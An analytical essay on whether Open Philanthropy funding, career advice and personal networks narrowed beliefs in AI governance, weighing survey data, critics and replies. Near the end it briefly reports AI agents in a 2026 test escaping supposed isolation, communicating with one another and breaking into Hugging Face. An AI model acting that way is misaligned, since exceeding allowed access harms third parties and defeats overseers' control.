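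This was screening for interest at least, and probably for belief too. It was also reasonable, because a foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes will look for people who want to prevent them, as a cancer charity looks for people who want to cure cancer. But in the numerical example, preferring holders raises r by the same amount whether the reason for the preference is good or bad. A sceptic who wanted to spend a year examining whether AI posed an existential risk at all might have engaged deeply with the question, but would have found it harder to describe a career devoted to reducing that risk.

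Open Philanthropy considered more than whether FHI agreed with it. Beckstead worried that FHI knew too little about machine learning and biotechnology and had little experience of policy. He also thought that its junior researchers got too little guidance, including relatively little from Bostrom. This counts against the idea that senior researchers at FHI systematically taught newcomers what to think, at least before the scholars programme began.

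The organisations also had other sources of money. In 2017, most of FHI's income came from academic grants, and its funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy planned to keep its share of CEA's budget below half, though it expected most of CEA's other donors to share its values fairly closely. Having more donors would not have made much difference to who was selected if they all preferred the same kind of recruit.

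### Shared staff and offices

Beckstead investigated four of the grants that linked these organisations: the 2017 grants to FHI, CEA and 80,000 Hours, and the large 2018 grant to FHI. He had also answered readers' questions in Brundage's career guide. Open Philanthropy cited his 2013 work when it defined "improving the long-term future" for people applying for career funding.

Other people had roles at more than one stage. Cotra was at Open Philanthropy and on GovAI's advisory board; Bowerman was at FHI and 80,000 Hours; Zwetsloot was at GovAI, CSET and Open Philanthropy; and Brewer was at GovAI and Open Philanthropy.

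Some of the organisations also shared office space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave $776,271 towards the office that FHI and CEA were to share with two research organisations. Longterm Wiki dates that grant to February 2020. Open Philanthropy separately gave £1.5 million for office space that FHI shared with other groups doing longtermist research.

This closeness had practical advantages. A grantmaker who knows a field can spot weak work quickly, and a newcomer who has lunch with staff from four organisations may hear of a job at any of them. To manage conflicts of interest, Open Philanthropy asks staff who investigate grants to disclose any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Such rules can prevent personal favours, but they do much less about colleagues who sincerely agree on which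 research is promising, since those colleagues have nothing to disclose.

The overlap also makes it hard to say which organisation recruited someone. Open Philanthropy (2017) found that many of 80,000 Hours' biggest successes seemed to have come from networking, and thought that other parts of the movement might well have produced the same career changes somewhat later. A graduate who turned down career advice could hear the same case from a student group or a friend at FHI. This probably made recruitment more reliable, and meant that people selecting candidates at different stages were likely to favour the same ones.

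### Engagement and longtermism in the EA Survey

The best available data on how beliefs vary with involvement come from effective altruists in general. In the 2020 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to rate 12 causes from 1 (should get no resources) to 5 (should be the top priority). People who described themselves as more engaged rated longtermist causes higher and "neartermist" causes, such as global poverty, lower. Global poverty still had the highest average rating overall.

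The pattern persisted in the 2022 *EA Survey*, in which 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to longtermist causes and 13% only to neartermist ones. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities in the 2024 survey.

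The 2022 figures offer a rough check on the numerical example. Among people who prioritised only one of the two kinds of cause, the odds of favouring longtermism were about 4.3 times as high among the highly engaged as among the less engaged. Two stages of selection with r slightly above 2 would produce a gap of that size, and so would persuading about 60% of the neartermists who became highly engaged.

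The 2019 survey provides some direct evidence of persuasion. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and that 54% of these, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. However, respondents were recalling their earlier views, and anyone who had changed their mind and then left the movement was unlikely to answer the survey.

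There is also evidence of attrition. Rethink Priorities compared average ratings from different years and found that support for work on AI risk had risen since 2015, while support for work on poverty had fallen. David Moss and Jacob Schmiess, who wrote the report, warned that this could reflect a change in who was answering, with neartermists dropping out and longtermists joining. A reader suggested the same explanation for the link with engagement, and said they knew many people who had lost interest in the movement partly because of its growing emphasis on the long term.

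Moss agreed that this was quite possible. In 2019, disagreement about causes had been the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in effective altruism. He also pointed out that among people who had joined in the same year, the more engaged were still more longtermist, and that priorities were more clearly linked to engagement than to time in the movement. If people were gradually adopting longtermism just by staying, one would expect time in the movement to matter more. But engagement may be a better measure of how many arguments someone has heard, so this is only weak evidence against persuasion.

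Moss suggested a way to tell whether neartermists were changing their views or dropping out. Analysts could estimate how many neartermists normally switch to longtermism each year, then follow people who joined at the same time through successive surveys. If the number of neartermists in that group fell faster than switching could explain, some had probably left or stopped answering.

Self-selection also fits the survey results, since people who already care about the long term have more reason to get involved. Screening probably contributed less, because anyone can join the movement and take the survey, but it may have affected who got the jobs and grants that keep people highly engaged. The results therefore fit all four processes to some degree.

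Shared beliefs are a poor guide to how strongly referrals, funding and selection each shaped opinion in AI governance. Someone who chooses to work on advanced AI will usually think it is important, just as most malaria researchers probably think malaria is.

### Personal ties and good arguments

A defender of the early recruiters could say that any new field finds its first members through personal ties. The recruiters had no established profession to draw on, so hiring the friends and students of people already in the field was almost unavoidable.

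This is a good reason to doubt that anyone planned to exclude outsiders, but it doesn't make shared beliefs less likely, because personal ties tend to connect similar people. The range of beliefs depended on which communities those ties led to. If the first nine people at the Oxford governance programme had come from arms control, labour economics and civil rights law as well as effective altruism, their friends would probably have disagreed more about what was urgent.

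The other rival explanation is that the arguments were good. Researchers who study the same evidence ought to converge, as biologists have on evolution. When Beckstead assessed CEA, he similarly assumed that if thoughtful, well-intentioned people change their choices because of reasonable arguments, the change is likely to be good.

If good arguments were the main cause of these shared beliefs, people from different backgrounds should find the arguments convincing, including people with no friends or job prospects in the movement. Those who studied the arguments longest should also agree most. The second prediction is a poor test, because people who find the first few arguments unconvincing rarely go on to study the rest.

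The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in a post on the EA Forum that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, while no comparable community had worked as hard on the other side. He quoted a discussion in which his forecasting group compared the situation with Christian apologetics, libertarianism and Marxism. In each, committed supporters know replies to all the common objections, and their opponents often don't know the replies exist. A neuroscientist who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will probably go back to neuroscience rather than spend years refining the objection.

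One reply in the same discussion was that such selection does not make a view wrong. Defenders of evolution also compiled long lists of answers to creationists, and they were right. Sempere thought AI risk was important and put the chance of doom at around 10%, but he objected to people treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

Philosophy of religion is a similar case. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* pointed out that most specialists in the subject believe in God, but that this doesn't mean most philosophers do, because believers have more reason to specialise in it. The commenter suspected a similar but weaker effect in a well-known survey of AI researchers, which only about 17% of those invited had answered.

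Good arguments explain some of the shared beliefs better than they explain others. Many AI researchers outside the movement shared its view of when advanced AI might arrive, and governments and companies have since taken the technology seriously for their own reasons. Longtermism has much less outside support. It depends on a moral judgement about people who do not yet exist, and outsiders can accept every forecast about AI and still reject that judgement.

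## Criticism that recruitment narrowed AI governance, and the replies

Critics have argued since at least 2021 that people who study catastrophic risks from AI think too much alike, and that this has harmed their work. Most of these critics wrote about existential risk research or AI safety as a whole, and governance was only a small part of either. They also tended to run three claims together:

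- Shared beliefs: newcomers held the same beliefs when they arrived, or soon adopted them.
- Skewed questions: these beliefs led researchers to neglect problems that they should have studied.
- Skewed policies: governments and companies therefore heard too narrow a range of proposals.

A field could be narrow in what its researchers believe, which problems they study or which laws they favour, and any one of these can be true without the others. For example, researchers with identical beliefs may study many different problems, and those who all work on one problem may want opposite laws.

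### Ahmed and colleagues on career advice

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues set out to learn how ideas about existential risk from AI had spread so quickly. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge and who influence policy through their expertise. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they examined the community's career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

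The researchers began with the FTX Future Fund's grants. The fund was the philanthropic arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed recalled that people in the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or maths, though some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*.

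The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the web forums and takes a job building language models. The student eventually realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping how companies, universities and politicians think about AI. In this story, career advice turns an interest into a job. Ahmed described how 80,000 Hours had argued that AI safety was neglected because everybody was working on AI ethics instead. By 2024, Ahmed thought AI safety had received so much money that it was no longer neglected.

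The study is good evidence that such a route existed, and that people on it read the same books, used the same forums and applied to the same funders. It is weaker evidence about selection, because the researchers did not compare successful applicants with rejected ones. They also started with people whom an effective altruist fund had chosen to support, so they were bound to find many links to the movement, as Open Philanthropy was in its 2020 survey.

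Most of the people Ahmed later interviewed were very earnest, but not all called themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Some mainly wanted a community where others would take their worries seriously. Ahmed still described the findings as preliminary for a talk that UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised, but they suggest that people can adopt the community's concern about AI without its moral philosophy.

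Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited that issue of *First Monday*, drew a stronger conclusion. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the movement's money had created a funnel that pulled scientists and policy specialists into a very specific ideology. He put its spending on congressional fellowships at $10 million a year, which roughly matches the grants to Horizon in US tax filings, though those grants also paid for fellows outside Congress. The recruitment was certainly deliberate, since the Centre for Effective Altruism had called its own outreach a funnel. Whether recruits were drawn into a single ideology is much less clear, because Open Philanthropy's first class of policy fellows included specialists in algorithmic fairness.

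Ahmed also complained about a lack of disclosure. Some people on the web forums had advised others to omit or play down a project's connection with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy published its grants, but someone reading a policy paper might not have known to look for them.

### Existential risk studies and their funders

One critic, Carla Zoe Cremer, was herself a research scholar at FHI. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. It also argued that the field's most influential approach depended on a "techno-utopian" view of the future, which combined longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, and transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits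 of human bodies and minds.

Existential risk is defined partly in terms of humanity's potential, and researchers can disagree about what that potential is. Two researchers might agree on how likely the world is to settle into a stable, low-technology society, but one might call this a perfectly good future and the other an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate research on how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are best, and to make policy recommendations more democratic. In AI governance, this separation would mean studying how an AI system might kill large numbers of people without first assuming that humanity ought to build such systems eventually.

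They also thought dependence on a few funders discouraged criticism. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether effective altruist funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

Their account shows that people in the field feared for their funding, which does harm even if no funder would have retaliated, but it doesn't show that any funder did. Some effective altruists replied that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked who else had suffered for criticising it. Other critics answered that there would be few examples if fear kept people from publishing. That is true, but it means a lack of examples fits both views equally well. A better test would be an anonymous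 survey asking grantees whether they had ever held back work because of a funder.

Cremer suggested reforms, including protection for whistleblowers, money for critical work and more bottom-up control over funding. In a passage quoted in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, she concluded that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting them adopted. Effective altruists had run an essay competition for criticism and left 253 comments on the paper, more discussion than most academic papers receive, but Cremer wanted to change who controlled the funding.

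### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader criticism in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's paper. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of the less familiar ones are older movements whose followers hoped to transform humanity through technology. Gebru and Torres traced the pursuit of AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition in the paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces.

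Their evidence is mainly an intellectual history of who read, inspired and worked with whom. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders had long been involved in them. Torres also argued that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI.

People who use an idea now may not share the beliefs of those who developed it. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but that doesn't mean today's statisticians are. Torres accepts part of this, and says many employees of AI companies reject the TESCREAL vision or don't know how close they are to it. The label also covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen, a technology investor whom Gebru and Torres also place in the group, wants companies to build AI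 as fast as they can.

Torres answers that even the people most worried about AGI want it eventually, once they know how to make it safe. If this is right, it matters more for governance than the historical argument does. A community that assumes AGI will or should eventually arrive will put most of its effort into managing that arrival, and may spend too little time on whether society could do without AGI.

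### A field that talks to itself

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that close social and financial ties can lead researchers to mistake groupthink for truth, a milder problem that does not require a utopian ideology. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work alongside one another, and many of their organisations depend on the same few donors. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew, since he would have to check a stranger from scratch.

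The article also criticises researchers for bypassing academic review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked some of them why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Much of the latest thinking in AI governance also went unpublished in the field's early years.

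Researchers have reasonable excuses for skipping peer review. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, head of the nonprofit Apollo Research, compared to three years in other fields because AI moves so quickly. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest donor and Transformer's main funder, so it was paying for some of the criticism of its own influence.

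*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The papers were also technical, so they provide little evidence about governance research.

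Navaie proposes changing how researchers test claims, not how they are recruited. Researchers would publish their data and methods, and commission at least one hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. Funders might set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for such work. Outsiders could then challenge a close-knit group without joining it. Replication suits laboratory experiments better than governance research, since nobody can replicate a judgement about how China would respond to a treaty. But a funder could pay sceptics to write the best possible case against an influential forecast or policy proposal.

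### How much the recruits agreed

Critics often support the claim about shared beliefs with facts about people's backgrounds. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the criticism that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular families, and so overlook what matters to everyone else. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey partly fits this description, since most respondents had studied at leading universities. However, people with the same education can disagree widely. Ahmed, for example, went to Berkeley and then Princeton, but came to very different conclusions from the survey's respondents.

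Evidence from recruiters is more direct. The EA Forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* reports that some newcomers were confused by the arguments but believed the conclusions anyway. Banerjee had seen much the same among students at Columbia.

Defenders of the field reply that its members argued constantly. They disagreed about whether transformative AI was a few years or several decades away, and about whether governments should license its developers. Some campaigned for a pause in AI development, while others took jobs at the AI companies. Ahmed agreed that the community was very divided on regulation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews using a standard list of questions, also found a range of views among people in the field, though its sample was not representative.

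The recruits' disagreements with one another are good evidence that they did not follow a party line, but weaker evidence against the claim that they shared a few basic assumptions. People who argue about whether to pause AI, for example, usually agree that advanced AI deserves more attention than most other problems, and their argument gives them little reason to reconsider that.

### What early researchers left out

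Brundage's 2017 guide encouraged recruits to put long-term problems ahead of present ones such as algorithmic bias. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the Oxford group covered mass unemployment, inequality and surveillance as well as arms races and accidents, but Dafoe was mainly interested in what much more powerful AI would do. Harms from existing algorithms, such as wrongly refused welfare payments, were outside the agenda's main concerns.

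The best defence of these priorities is that almost nobody else was working on advanced AI. According to Transformer, safety researchers worked almost alone for nearly a decade, and until quite recently most academics dismissed them as fringe. If Brundage was right that little AI policy work was long-term, then a few dozen recruits made AI policy research as a whole more varied, however similar they were to one another. Funding the same number of fairness researchers instead would have added to a field that already had conferences and university posts.

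The defence weakens as the field grows. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers with that much support have less excuse for leaving whole subjects to others, particularly when governments ask them for advice on AI in general.

Published papers give a rough idea of what each side neglects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety, including work from FHI and GovAI, with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. It labelled up to three risks in each paper, based on the paper's title and abstract.

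| Almost only in AI ethics papers | Almost only in AI safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that manage workers | Systems that improve themselves | Inadequate governance |
| Unequal effects on the environment | Collusion between AI agents | Systems that nobody can interpret |
| No way to appeal against automated decisions | Tampering with an agent's rewards | Unreliable benchmarks |
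| Data collection without consent | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Malicious use |

AI ethics researchers often involved members of the public in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did. They also examined AI's current effects on jobs and the environment in much more detail. The two sets of papers have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everybody's prose sound the same. Most of the safety papers were technical, and one person did all the labelling. The study also did not cover funding or recruitment, so it does not explain the gap it found in the research.

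A gap in what a field studies is a fault when it gives researchers worse answers to their own questions. Otherwise, it may reflect specialisation rather than a problem with recruitment, just as earthquake engineers don't study house fires. For example, someone who wants to know whether employees would report a dangerous AI system needs to understand how companies treat their workers. Someone designing public oversight of advanced AI could learn from ethics researchers who have spent years consulting the public.

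Researchers can also create a bias by deciding what counts as their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this conflicts with how many researchers and organisations use the term, partly because those groups tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. If officials adopt the narrower meaning, new government money for AI safety may not reach people who study faulty welfare software.

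### The critics' own networks

AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These two figures are lower than the overall one, probably because they count work with people who belong to both fields.

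Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record across safety and ethics, although they judged this from keywords, so someone could qualify by using terms from both fields. Despite this overlap, 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Safety researchers were slightly more likely than ethics researchers to stay within their own group, but the difference is too small to support the idea that only one community is insular.

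The *First Monday* issue was itself reviewed in a way close to what critics object to in AI safety, where people who already agree on the main points assess one another's research. Its editors collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, partly because earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too general. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, in a process Metcalf called "supportive". The editors were open about this, and it may have rescued good papers from unfair reviewers.

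If both groups are insular, the criticism still applies to the AI safety community, and an official who listens to only one group will get a partial view. But the reply suggests that effective altruist recruitment was not the only cause of insularity, since AI ethics became insular without a comparable system of career advice, student groups and fellowships.

### From research to policy

Critics have the least direct evidence for the claim that recruitment skewed policy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared two American approaches whose standards differ enough that a model could meet either one and fail the other. In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House tried to make AI safe in normal use through independent audits, limits on the use of data and protection from discrimination. Two years later, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill intended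 mainly to stop certain AI models from causing mass deaths or enormous financial damage.

Wang shows that different ideas of safety lead to different laws, and links one of them to the community that Ahmed and colleagues described. But attributing those differences to recruitment would require knowing who proposed the main clauses, how those people entered the field, and what they would otherwise have proposed. Politico's investigation of the fellows in Washington did not establish this either. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the community's influence had limits. The 2023 federal executive order on AI covered civil rights and job losses as well as biosecurity, which suggests that concern about catastrophe does not always displace other concerns.

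Ahmed worries that politicians have limited time. In the interview with Hendrix, Ahmed argued that they were giving in to "manufactured urgency" and might pass laws that changed nothing. Ahmed said that instructions for making biological weapons had been online for decades, and that anyone using them would still need a laboratory and materials. This is a fair objection to a particular policy. Tests can partly settle how much an AI system adds to what a determined person could already find, regardless of who first raised the concern.

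Ahmed later pointed to the press as another route to influence, saying in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists were paying for journalism fellows in major newsrooms and that some of these fellows arrived with AI safety views. Ahmed also estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential figures in AI came from the AI safety field. The estimate suggests that readers could mistake a minority view for the consensus, though it does not show that favouritism put those people on the lists.

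*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, extends the criticism to the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It argues that the field's focus on catastrophe shaped these frameworks, and that companies wrote them internally without consulting the communities their products affect. However, companies write most of their policies this way, and would probably have written the safety frameworks the same way whoever had advised them.

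A stronger form of the argument is that hardly anyone proposes certain options. Ahmed thought the community accepted that companies would keep selling AI on a huge scale, and so rarely asked where people could avoid using it. Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the *First Monday* issue, preferred AI built for one well-defined task, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control it more easily. Some people in AI safety want to stop developing more general systems, but Ahmed noted that this faction was not particularly well funded. Recruitment may therefore have had less effect on the range of opinions than funders had on which policies received serious money.

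### What events up to late 2026 change

In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who predicted AI disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once the time was up. Neither had happened by late 2026, but AI systems had begun to escape their developers' control in small ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

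These events make it hard to dismiss research on controlling advanced AI as pure speculation. They also strengthen the defence that somebody needed to start early, because training researchers and building institutions takes years. They give much less support to the recruits' other beliefs. A break-in by AI agents doesn't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and no event could show that future generations deserve priority over people alive today.

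Events also cannot show that the group was well composed. A jury drawn from one family might convict the right person, but that would not justify choosing juries that way. The group should be compared with a more varied one given the same money. That group might have missed the danger altogether, as most academics did, but it might also have been better prepared for other problems that arrived at the same time. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause. Dafoe's agenda had included unemployment, but it was AI ethics researchers who had studied labour in detail.

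A narrow group may also find it harder to win public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was written in 2026 after a violent attack, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned. It suggests that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition, leaving people who were frightened and angry about AI with few political outlets. This is one writer's interpretation of a single attack, but organisers who had spent years recruiting at a few elite universities were not well placed to start a mass movement.

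Recent incidents also give the two research communities more reason to cooperate. When AI agents break into a company's computers, a safety researcher will ask why the controls failed, and an ethics researcher will ask who is liable and how victims can get redress. A regulator needs answers to all these questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working together on such shared problems, an approach they call "critical bridging". They prefer it to attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sharing conferences without really talking, and they raise the possibility of joint PhD programmes and common standards for peer review.

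They don't expect the two sides to reconcile their moral views, and some of the two sides' proposals will remain incompatible. They also admit that cooperation could go too far, because critics eager to compromise may help companies look responsible while regulation gets weaker.
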